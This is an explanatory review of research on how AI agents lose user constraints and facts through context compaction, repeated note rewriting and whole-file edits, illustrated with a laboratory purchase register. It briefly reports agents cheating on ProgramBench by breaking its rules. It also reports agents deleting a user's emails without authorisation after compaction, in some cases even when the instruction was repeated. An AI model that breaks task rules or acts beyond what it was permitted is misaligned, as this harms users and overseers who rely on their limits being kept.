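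Salle and colleagues then compared five strategies at the 160,000-token threshold. By default, the working model wrote its own summary. The alternatives were to clear old tool output as well, save a copy of the full context to disk, delete the model's earlier reasoning before summarising, or have a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary. None of the alternatives beat the default by more than the margin of error. Deleting the reasoning and using Haiku's summaries each cut GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, but neither change clearly hurt Claude Opus 4.6.

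Saving the old context to disk made no difference on PaperBench for the two models with large windows, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell to about 0.24. This is surprising because the saved copy contained everything the summary left out. One likely reason is that these agents already had most of what they needed in their working files. An agent must also suspect that something is missing before it searches an old transcript for it.

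Later summaries left out more of the task's rules, which the task scores don't show. ProgramBench's instructions forbid the agent to copy the original program, use the internet or submit anything but an original implementation. These rules appear once, in the first message. Claude Sonnet 5 checked whether each summary restated them, and a person who labelled 110 of the summaries mostly agreed with it. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules out of three, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. The tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this rise may come from the mix of models, because the models that dropped the most rules also compacted most often and so wrote a larger share of the later summaries.

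| Model | Summaries missing at least one rule | Summaries missing all three | Average number of rules missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 0% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 25% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 80% | 2.73 |

Some agents did cheat, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may even explain the missing rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it.

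The researchers also examined 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent, and extracted 269 constraints that users gave before a compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81 per cent of these. They dropped only 6.2 per cent of the feature requirements (what to build), but 35.9 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone.

On some benchmarks, an agent can keep its score after forgetting the user's rules, because it usually runs into trouble when it loses a fact but not when it loses a prohibition. If it forgets which function it was repairing, the tests fail and it reads the code again. If it forgets that it mustn't use the internet, the download works and no error alerts it. The agent can see from its files what it has built so far, but rarely what the user told it not to do. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly"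 because the goal is fixed, the progress is on disk, and the score measures the product.

A purchase register is also compaction-friendly, because the agent can reopen it after a compaction and see every entry. But if the manager gave the instruction about email prices only in conversation, nothing in the register would remind the agent of it.

### How many instructions survive

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured what can happen when a summary loses such an instruction. They had gpt-oss-120b review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction but did so in 30 afterwards. The summary had lost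 the instruction in 28 of those 30.

The researchers then built a larger test, CONPACT (called COMPINT in an earlier version of the paper). They inserted 15 different constraints into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions, usually once and near the start. On average, 17 per cent of the constraints survived compaction. The strongest summariser, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent, depending on the setting. In a separate test on 126 constraints that occurred naturally in programming tasks, no method kept more than 28.6 per cent.

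These figures are much lower than the 81 per cent that Salle and colleagues found in real sessions, probably in part because Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open-weight models. They also made many of the long contexts by joining separate conversations, so the constraint often had little to do with the text around it. In the real sessions, the constraints applied to the work in progress, and people may have repeated the ones they cared about. The 17 per cent is a poor estimate for a current leading model, but it shows how easily a single early instruction can get lost.

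Most summarisers kept somewhat more of the constraints that came near the end of the context, and labelling a constraint as important also helped somewhat. In the tool-using sessions, about 90 per cent of constraints survived when the context was 10,000 tokens long, and the share fell as the context grew. Compacting earlier might therefore keep more constraints each time, but it also means compacting more often, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure the combined effect over a whole session.

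### When compaction makes tasks fail

Scores stayed flat in Salle and colleagues' study, but they fell after compression in *CompAct-Bench*, which used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs. The researchers stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, had one of twelve models compress the history to about 10 per cent of its length, and let the same agent continue with the files as they were. The agent then succeeded 56.7 per cent of the time on average, and 68.5 per cent with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

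The agent could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so a continuation that took a longer route would fail even if it was going well. The agents in Salle and colleagues' study, by contrast, had hours to recover.

The two main types of task showed opposite trends. In web searches, the success rate fell from 52.9 per cent when the compaction came a quarter of the way through to 34.6 per cent when it came at three-quarters. In programming, it rose from 64.0 to 86.1 per cent. A search agent's findings exist mostly in its context, so there is more to lose as the search goes on, but a programming agent's work accumulates in files. When the programming agent continued from the files of a run that was three-quarters finished, with no summary, it still succeeded 71.9 per cent of the time.

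In the failed runs, omissions and distortions in the summaries were also linked to different errors. Runs whose summaries left out something critical were 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Summaries that presented a tentative finding as settled were more common in runs that stopped too early. In a register, the first error could mean a second entry for the same delivery, while treating a tentative finding as settled could mean recording a provisional price as final.

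In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute that lost facts are the main problem. They tested MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld, a set of simulated applications where the agent can look up earlier information again at any time. If lost facts were the main cause of failure, summarising earlier messages should work better than dropping the oldest ones. But with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, dropping messages worked as well or slightly better. The summary was clearly ahead only at the smallest budget, by 72.8 to 42.2 per cent.

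The researchers propose that the agent loses its place in the task. To test this, they restored the same application state at 590 compaction points and let the agent continue from either its context before compaction or the new summary. With the summary, its first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to hit an error, and the agent later repeated more of its earlier tool calls. In another test, they sampled the agent's next action at the last step of a task. With a 2,000-token budget, the agent ended the task in 44.6 per cent of samples with a summary, 77.2 per cent with only the most recent messages, and 66.6 per cent with the full history.

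Min and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully separate the effects of omitted information, distorted progress and poor use of information the summary kept. Their result also depends on facts being easy to fetch again, which isn't true of a spoken instruction or a search finding that nobody saved. In contrast, *Slipstream* attributes about 90 per cent of the compaction failures in its own tasks to omissions. The two accounts are compatible if the omitted information is often the agent's position in the task, for example that it has entered lines 1 to 4 of a delivery note but not line 5.

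Summaries also differ from one attempt to the next. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four open-weight models with between 8 and 120 billion parameters. As the input grew 48-fold, from 2,000 to about 98,000 tokens, the average summary grew only about threefold, from 981 to 3,015 tokens. On long inputs, asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a concise one barely changed the length.

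When Cim and colleagues summarised the same text ten times with the same prompt, the standard deviation of the summaries' length was 20 to 34 per cent of the average for inputs of 4,000 tokens, and 43 to 172 per cent for inputs of 96,000. Summaries of the longer inputs also differed more in content. An agent repeating the same task might therefore keep a lot number in one run and lose it in another. Cim and colleagues propose summarising a long history in separate blocks of about 4,000 tokens, the size at which the summaries were generally most stable.

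### What to keep outside the summary

The most direct remedy is pinning, in which the harness copies important text into every new context without having a model restate it. Wang and colleagues tested this for user constraints. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read only the user's messages and extracted any constraints into a separate list, which the harness attached to each summary. The list kept 90 to 95 per cent of the constraints. With it, the agent chose the permitted option in 93 to 96 per cent of test questions, compared with about 54 per cent with the summary alone.

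Since a model builds the list, it can still miss a constraint. For a register, it is safer to pin the user's own words:

- the system prompt and the message that set the task
- every standing instruction from the user, word for word, until someone withdraws it
- the location of the register and of the saved source documents
- the identifier of each unfinished document, with the last line the agent entered
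- the last few turns, including any error messages

The prices and lot numbers themselves don't belong on this list. With them, the list would soon grow as long as the register. The agent should write them to the register before the harness compacts the context, and look them up there afterwards.

Pinning an instruction doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even when the first message after compaction repeated the instruction. If breaking the instruction would do real damage, the harness should block the action, for example by not storing a price from an email until the manager has confirmed it.

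### Testing a summary before accepting it

A harness normally adopts a summary as soon as the model has written it. After that, the agent acts on the summary, so its behaviour will look consistent even if the summary is wrong. In an example from *Slipstream*, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summary contained an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the program broke when the agent followed it.

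*Slipstream* avoids this by letting the agent continue from the full context while another process writes the summary. The agent completes two to four more steps on average in that time, and those steps show what it needed from the context. A judge model then checks that the summary contains the facts and constraints the agent used in those steps and that it would lead to the same plan. If the summary passes, the harness adopts it and adds the new steps. If it fails, the harness repairs it using the judge's diagnosis.

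In tests with two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, this method raised success by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on programming tasks and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on web searches. Writing the summary in parallel without judging it saved time but didn't improve accuracy, so the gain came from the judging. The judge rejected at most 8.5 per cent of summaries.

The check covers only what the agent needs in the next few steps. It would probably catch a summary that omitted the delivery note the agent was halfway through, but not one that omitted a rule about the month-end report. The harness can add a simpler test for exact values, in which a program collects the lot numbers, amounts and dates from the unfinished work and confirms that each appears, character for character, in the summary or in a stored entry. This test finds missing values, but it won't detect an error where the summary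 lists the ethanol's price for the acetone.

Before deployment, the laboratory can also use Min and colleagues' paired test to compare summary prompts. For each run, the laboratory restores a copy of the system to the same point. It then lets the agent continue with and without the summary, and counts the extra errors and repeated actions. The agent will really write to the register during the test, so the laboratory needs a test copy of it. A good result is evidence for the prompt, but the same prompt can give a different summary each time, so the harness still has to check each summary and keep the old context until the new one has passed.

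## Rewriting stored notes again and again

The notes that an agent keeps for later tasks have to last much longer than a compaction summary, which is only needed until the end of a task. Many memory systems keep rewriting these notes. Researchers call it consolidation when a system merges or rewrites stored notes into fewer or more general ones. For example, the laboratory's agent might keep a page of notes on each supplier and rewrite it every evening to include the day's news. After 250 working days, it has rewritten the page 250 times, each time starting from its own previous version. The content can gradually change with these rewrites, which is known as paraphrase drift.

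### How a supplier's terms wear away

A language model writes one token at a time and favours tokens that are likely given the text so far. Zhang argues that this is why rewritten notes get worse, in the web article *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, which is about a study described below. Unusual details are made of unlikely tokens, so the model is most likely to drop them when it restates a note and to use more typical wording instead. The harness then stores the result as if it were a fact, and the next pass starts from it. Zhang doesn't measure the probability of the lost details, so this is an interpretation, but it fits the experiments.

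The table shows how this could happen to one supplier term in the purchase register. The example is invented and does not come from a real model's output.

| Version | Stored text | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Unopened bottles may be returned within 14 days of delivery for a credit of 92.5 per cent, if stored below 25 °C. | |
| Rewrite 1 | Unopened bottles stored below 25 °C can be returned within 14 days for a 92.5 per cent credit. | The 14 days no longer have a starting point. |
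| Rewrite 2 | Unopened bottles can be returned within 14 days for a credit of about 90 per cent. | The storage condition is gone and the number is rounded. |
| Rewrite 3 | Bottles can be returned within two weeks for most of the price. | "Unopened" and the percentage are gone. |
| Rewrite 4 | The supplier gives refunds within two weeks. | A partial credit has become a refund. |

Each version is a reasonable summary of the one before it, so a checker that compared only neighbouring versions might pass them all. By the fourth rewrite, "92.5 per cent" has become "most of the price", and the model cannot recover the original figure.

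Small losses add up quickly. If each pass keeps a given qualifier with probability $p$, independently of the other passes, the qualifier survives $n$ passes with probability $p^n$. At 99 per cent per pass, that is

$$0.99^{250} \approx 0.08$$

after a year of nightly rewrites. Real losses are probably less even than this, because wording that the model would have chosen anyway is more likely to survive.

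### Chains of translations and summaries

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, measured this kind of drift over 100 rounds in 450 English texts of 100 to 200 words, drawn from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. In each round, a model translated the text into another language and back, and the result became the input for the next round. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They measured how much of the original wording survived and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the individual claims in each version against the original.

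Accuracy fell in every language, but much faster in some than in others. On the news articles, Llama lost factual accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. When the chain mixed two models and four intermediate languages, the factuality score had fallen to 0.054 out of 1 by the tenth round.

In one chain, the original article was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. The digits stayed the same through all 100 rounds, but the currency changed, and the amount went from a car's value to a fine and then to compensation.

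Mohamed and colleagues also had models repeatedly rephrase 30 of the news articles, with an instruction to preserve the full meaning. The wording changed rapidly. Factual accuracy fell more steadily and was still falling after 100 rounds.

A stricter prompt and a lower temperature slowed the distortion in translation. The prompt forbade adding, omitting or modifying any details, and temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. With the temperature close to zero, factual accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. The text can still be wrong after that, because nothing in the chain restores what the first two rounds removed. The models were also small by current standards, and translating through Thai distorts a text more than tidying an English note does, so the rates don't apply to a current agent.

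People lose information in a similar way. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019), online workers shortened 16 medical abstracts in five steps, from about 2,000 characters to 64, each seeing only the previous version. Other workers wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the original. At a given length, the chained summaries correctly stated the study's conclusion about 25 percentage points less often, while less important details about the participants often survived. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a lower risk of death once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors, but the final summary in its chain contradicted this.

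But a good intermediate summary could help the next worker. Ribeiro and colleagues found that in summaries based on the best version from the previous step, most kinds of fact, though not the conclusion, survived at least as well as in summaries of the original. Summaries that kept more of the original's key phrases also lost less at later steps.

### Facts missing from agents' notes

Stored notes can quickly lose important details as an agent rewrites them. Liu and Zhao put agent memories through repeated extraction and consolidation, then counted errors in when an event happened (timing) and in whether it was planned, uncertain or completed (status). In a register, a status error could turn "the supplier plans to replace the bottles" into "the supplier replaced the bottles". With Gemma-4-31B, timing errors rose from 8.4 per cent of entries at extraction to 69.7 per cent by the fourth round,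 and status errors rose from 15.8 to 78.1 per cent. With Qwen3-30B, both error rates ended above 90 per cent. The set of entries and the writing settings also varied between rounds, so repeated rewriting may not explain the whole rise.

*Facts as First Class Objects* reports a similar test with 20 project constraints planted in an 88-turn conversation. After three rounds of summarising the previous summary, an average of 46 per cent of the constraints were still correct and 53 per cent were gone, over five runs. If every round lost the same proportion, each kept about 77 per cent of the constraints that remained. The model gave no sign of uncertainty about the missing constraints and carried on with default choices.

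Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, compared stores that keep the raw text with memories that a model rewrites. They ran each system through 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens in all, then checked which planted facts were still in memory. The table shows the percentage of facts missing.

| Memory system | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6-luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
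| Naive RAG (searches the raw text) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-managed notes | 76 | 9 | 17 | 1 |
| Summarize | 88 | 56 | 22 | 60 |
| Consolidating | 88 | 97 | 30 | 88 |

Using a newer model greatly reduced losses when the model managed its own notes, but Claude Haiku 5.5 lost far more facts than its predecessor in the other two rewriting systems. Zhu and colleagues found that every model lost facts when its memory was held to a tight length limit. Rewriting can preserve most facts, but even the best result in those three rows, a 1 per cent loss, would mean 200 missing fields in a register of 20,000.

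### Correct solutions, faulty lessons

An agent's notes might also go wrong because its experiences were misleading. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, removed this possibility by giving the agent correct solutions to ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to work out the rule for transforming a coloured grid from a few examples.

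GPT-5.4 first solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. The researchers then gave it the same puzzles one at a time, with the correct solutions, and had it update a set of written lessons after each one. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only about 54 per cent of the puzzles with the lessons in its context. (The paper's abstract presents 54 per cent as the failure rate, but the detailed results show that it is the success rate.) When the model instead drew its lessons from all the same solutions at once, its score stayed at or near 100 per cent, so the repeated updating caused the drop.

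The fall from 100 per cent probably overstates the effect, since the researchers used puzzles the model had already solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. In ten repeats, GPT-5.4 averaged 55.8 per cent with the repeatedly updated lessons and 70.0 per cent with lessons drawn from the whole set. On a larger set of 33 puzzles, it averaged 58.5 per cent without memory and 38.5 per cent after ten rounds of consolidation, which is still a large loss for notes based entirely on correct answers. Without memory, it solved all 33 at least once in ten attempts, but with the consolidated lessons it never solved 13 of them.

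The pattern also appeared on other benchmarks. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, scores rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes below the score without memory. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent scored 0.64 with lessons from eight examples but 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. In ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, raw logs of earlier attempts raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 52 to 91 per cent, while three systems that turned the logs into lessons reached only 57 to 75 per cent.

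Newer models' scores also fell from their peaks when the models had full control over their notes. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without memory, peaked at 80 and ended at 68, while DeepSeek V4 Pro started at 28, peaked at 40 and ended at 18. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58 to 48 but stayed above its starting score of 40. Each score comes from only 50 puzzles, and the peak is the best of several checkpoints, so chance may account for part of these declines.

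Zhang and colleagues changed what GPT-5.4 could see and do when it updated its lessons, to find out which part of the update causes the damage. They tested it on new puzzles after 400 updates.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, without rewriting any | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
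| Keep the raw solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Accuracy rose by about 21 points when the model could delete existing lessons but not rewrite them. Hiding earlier lessons from the model raised accuracy by 20 points over only letting it add lessons, which suggests that mistakes in old lessons had influenced new ones. The gain from hiding lessons disappeared when the model received eight puzzles per update instead of one. Storing raw solutions still gave the highest accuracy, so some information was already lost when the model first wrote a lesson.

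The lessons show how this happened. The model merged puzzles of different types into a single rule, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted its lessons too closely to the examples it had seen. In an example from Zhang, GPT-5-mini first wrote a lesson to find the object with the "max size". After 50 rounds, the lesson referred only to the maximum of some unspecified numeric attribute.

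Long prompts don't explain the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered the score by less than 4 points. An automatic search for a better prompt recovered part of the loss, raising the score from 47.9 to 66.3 per cent, but the resulting prompt included an instruction to treat the stored strategy as a tentative hint.

The study doesn't give an error rate for prices or lot numbers, because these lessons are gist memories and the scores measure whether the agent can solve a puzzle. But dropping the conditions from a lesson is the same kind of error as turning "unopened bottles" into "bottles".

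### A playbook that shrank in one step

The damage can also be sudden. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a case on AppWorld, the set of simulated applications mentioned earlier. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model rewrites its entire collection of strategies after every task. At step 60, the collection was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step, the model rewrote the collection as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent scored with no collection at all. The paper calls this "context collapse".

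This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often the failure happens. This kind of failure is also one of the easier ones to catch, because the harness can block any rewrite that makes a file much shorter and keep the old version until someone has reviewed the change. A size check wouldn't catch a file that slowly loses a few words at a time.

The paper's own method, ACE, avoids rewriting the whole collection. It stores each strategy as a separate item with an identifier and counts how often the item helped or misled the agent. After each task, a model proposes a few new items, and ordinary code merges them into the collection. With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE averaged 59.5 per cent on AppWorld, compared with 51.9 for Dynamic Cheatsheet and 42.4 for the agent alone.

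Keeping notes as separate items doesn't fully solve the problem. In tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, ACE's score on AppWorld fell 50 points from its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points with Claude Sonnet 5. ACE also removes items that are similar in meaning. This makes sense for strategies, but it could delete one of two nearly identical purchase entries.

### When consolidation is worth it

Keeping everything also has drawbacks. Raw histories grow without limit, and 400 ARC-AGI puzzles with their solutions take up about 250,000 tokens. Anyone reading a log of past cases also has to work out what they have in common. If a supplier has delivered late on 12 of its last 15 orders, a note recording that is more useful to someone planning an experiment than the 15 delivery notes.

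Consolidation can also remove outdated facts. In Zhu and colleagues' test with GPT-6-luna, when a fact had changed, the system that searched the raw text gave an outdated value 54 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the consolidating system. But with the same model, the consolidating system had also lost 97 per cent of the planted facts.

Consolidated lessons sometimes work better than raw logs. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on AppWorld, ACE, which consolidates lessons, scored 74 per cent, while methods that used raw logs scored between 59 and 70 per cent.

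The experiments suggest that consolidation is more likely to help when the model works on one type of material at a time, because mixed batches lead it to merge rules that don't belong together. Consolidating less often, with more examples each time, also seems to help. GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 puzzles was 59.0 per cent when it updated its lessons every 32 puzzles, and 43.2 per cent when it updated them after every puzzle. Reliable feedback also matters. *Agentic Context Engineering* reports that without correct answers to learn from, ACE's accuracy at labelling figures in financial filings fell to 67.3 per cent, below the 70.7 per cent the model achieved on its own.

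The laboratory could therefore let its agent consolidate observations about suppliers once a month, one supplier at a time. The agent should leave the prices, lot numbers and terms unchanged.

### Rebuilding from the original

A system can stop errors from building on each other by writing each new version of a note from the original text instead of from the last version. A summary may still leave something out, but the next one starts from the full text again.

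This only works if the system keeps the original. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) concludes that whether a memory can be corrected depends on what it contains, however capable the model is. Without the source, a model either declines to answer or confidently gives a wrong value. The paper recommends keeping whatever can't be recomputed and marking whether it is complete. For example, the supplier may later correct the ethanol price in the laboratory's order of acetone and ethanol. The agent can then calculate the new total from a note with both line totals, marked "2 of 2 lines", but not from a note with only "total €1,543.80".

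Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, turn this into a general design called SSGM. The agent works from a memory it can change, while an append-only log keeps the raw observations. Before each write, a check rejects anything that contradicts a protected set of core facts. Periodically, a separate process compares the memory with the log and corrects it.

Lam and colleagues give a simple argument for why this should limit drift. Suppose each update adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$. After $T$ updates, the total error is at most $T\varepsilon$. If the system corrects its memory against the log every $N$ updates, and each correction leaves an error of at most $\rho$, then the total never exceeds

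$$N\varepsilon + \rho.$$

If the agent rewrites a supplier page nightly and corrects it every five working days, the limit is $5\varepsilon + \rho$, compared with $250\varepsilon$ after a year without correction.

The argument assumes that the correction works, which is the hard part if a model has to do it. SSGM also measures drift by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that vector stores use. That could detect "likes mild spicy food" turning into "loves very spicy food", but prices of €45.80 and €48.50 would probably have almost the same embeddings, so a register would also need a field-by-field comparison. An overly strict check on what gets written would reject real changes, such as a new address, as Lam and colleagues acknowledge.

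Lam and colleagues ran no experiments on SSGM, and they present the limit on drift as a hypothesis for future work. The best evidence for the underlying idea comes from other studies. In Ribeiro and colleagues' study, workers preserved the conclusion better when they summarised the original. In another, GPT-5.4 did better with lessons drawn from the whole set of solutions than with lessons it had updated one by one.

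Rebuilding is practical for the purchase register. At 20 entries a day, a month of 21 working days has 420 entries, or about 21,000 tokens at 50 tokens each, which fits easily in a current model's context window. The agent can write each monthly overview from those entries without reading the previous overview, and ordinary code can calculate the totals. Rereading the paperwork takes about 420,000 tokens a month, so the laboratory might do that only for the suppliers' terms, where the exact wording matters most.

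## Editing one entry without damaging the others

The agent can rebuild a monthly overview from the register, but it has to keep the register itself intact through every edit. If the laboratory's supplier corrects the price of an ethanol order from €45.80 to €46.20 a bottle, the agent has to change that one entry and leave the other 4,999 unchanged. A silent overwrite occurs when the agent also changes or deletes another value without instruction and no error or notice appears.

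### Two routes to a silent overwrite

If an agent corrects the ethanol price in a register by rewriting the whole file, it also regenerates every lot number and every other price, and it can get any of them wrong. The corrected price may well be right, so a person who checks only the correction will miss any errors elsewhere.

The agent can also erase a change it never saw. For example, it reads the register at 9:00, a staff member corrects a lot number at 9:02, and the agent saves its edited copy at 9:05. This restores the old lot number. Database engineers call this a lost update. It can happen even if the model copies every character perfectly, because the copy is out of date.

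Agents are especially prone to lost updates because they are slow. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, point out that a database transaction takes milliseconds, whereas an agent may think for minutes between reading a value and writing. The value also stays in the agent's context, and the model keeps treating it as current until something makes the agent reread it.

Such errors occur in published software. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, with the project's own regression test. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) lists another in an NVIDIA NeMo project, where parallel steps wrote to the same field and the software had no rule for combining the results. The developers have fixed it.

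It is harder to say how often this happens. In Khan's tests with GPT-4o, agents acted on an outdated value in 1, 35 or 100 per cent of sessions, depending on the workload. Khan designed the 1 and 100 per cent workloads to produce those results, so the figures show how much the rate depends on the workload but don't estimate a typical rate.

### Measuring damage with reversible edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) is the largest study of regeneration errors. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

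Writing a correct answer for every edit takes a lot of work, so the researchers used pairs of instructions that cancel out. In one pair, the model splits a charity's accounting ledger into separate files by expense category, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger. The model gets each instruction in a fresh session, so it can't look back at the original.

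A program then compares the result with the starting document. For each domain, it extracts the parts that matter and scores how well their values and meaning match. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score considerably, but writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't.

The main experiment chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The documents were mostly 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it didn't need. The table shows the average score out of 100 for five of the 19 models. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

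| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

Across all 19 models, the average loss was about 50 per cent. A short test predicted the final score poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5 and 91.1), but finished at 48.3 and 64.1.

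Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. Python code was the only domain where most models (17 of 19) were ready. Models also did better on database schemas, and on repetitive, highly structured documents generally, than on fiction or earnings statements. The researchers connect this with earlier findings that models are strongest on tasks where a program can check their answers and reward them during training. A purchase register is structured and repetitive, which should help, but a wrong price or lot number doesn't stop the register from working, as a mistake in code often stops a program.

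### A few large failures

About 80 per cent of the total loss came from a small number of bad edits. A model would often reconstruct the document almost perfectly for several rounds, then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. The stronger models had these large failures later and less often, but they were no better at avoiding small errors.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading models mostly kept it but introduced errors. These errors are harder to find than deletions. A program can catch a missing purchase by counting entries, but the count stays the same when a price changes.

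Scores were much lower on longer documents. GPT-5.4 finished with a score of 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered scores by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 after 20, so a short test would badly underestimate the effect. The finished purchase register is 250,000 tokens long, 25 times the largest size in this test.

GPT-5.4's score kept falling in longer runs, reaching 58.7 after 100 edits, though it fell more slowly in the second half. Unneeded files in the context had a smaller effect, lowering the score from 94.7 to 94.3 after two edits and from 77.8 to 71.5 after 20.

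Four models did worse at editing documents when Laban and colleagues gave them a simple harness with tools to read files, write files and run code. Scores fell by about 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4's fell from 71.5 to 68.3. Running code lets a model edit a document without retyping it, but the models often used the tools to write out whole files anyway. GPT-4.1 relied on code for only 10 per cent of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45 per cent. The models also used tools 8 to 12 times per task, which filled their context with more text. Developers therefore can't rely on a model to choose a safer way to edit just because the harness offers one.

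### What the scores mean for a single correction

For DELEGATE-52, the researchers chose edits that transform much of a document and left out tasks that a short program could do. The tasks are closer to having the agent divide the register by supplier and then put it back together than to having it change one price, so these figures are not error rates for a single price change. The researchers also found that splitting, merging and classifying were significantly harder than local changes to text.

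A low score could also reflect a refusal to do the task rather than damage. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, examined 12,409 edits and found that the models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8 per cent of them. In about one edit in six, the model did only part of what the instruction required. A partial edit is easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which the researchers published after the paper attracted attention, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It cautions that the basic harness doesn't represent production systems, which may have verification loops and specialised tools. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34 per cent over 20 edits, and for Python at less than 1 per cent. It doesn't retract any result,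 but it limits the claim to agents that transform documents repeatedly without safeguards, which fairly describes an agent that rewrites its own register every night.

All of these models are now out of date, and progress has been fast. The score rose from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT-5.4 in 16 months.

### Newer agents on office files

More recent tests on office files suggest that unrequested changes remain a problem, although these tests don't repeat DELEGATE-52's long chains. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 210 tasks on spreadsheets, documents, presentations and PDFs. A program checked both the requested change and specified parts of the file that should have stayed the same. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in Codex with written guidance on each file type, passed 67.1 per cent of the tasks. On the most complex spreadsheet tasks, success rates fell to nearly zero.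 One common failure was "destructive editing", in which an agent flattens a structured object into plain text or breaks a formula or table.

The harness mattered at least as much as the model. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8 per cent of the tasks with a fixed set of document tools, 52.4 per cent with a command line, and 64.8 per cent in Codex without the guidance.

Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested three agent products in September, including Codex with gpt-6-sol. On 50 easy tasks, Codex made every requested change correctly but failed eight tasks because a hidden worksheet had become visible, which may be harmless but wasn't requested. On 70 medium tasks, Codex met all the requirements for the requested changes in 49, but failed five of those because it had changed something it should have preserved.

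None of the three products passed any of the 50 hard tasks, each of which required matching updates to a spreadsheet, a document and a presentation. A single failed check fails the whole task, so an agent could fail a task it had mostly done correctly. The agents also missed many of the requested changes, so damage to other content isn't the only explanation for the failures. Wu and Wu acknowledge that their checks may reject some legitimate alternatives.

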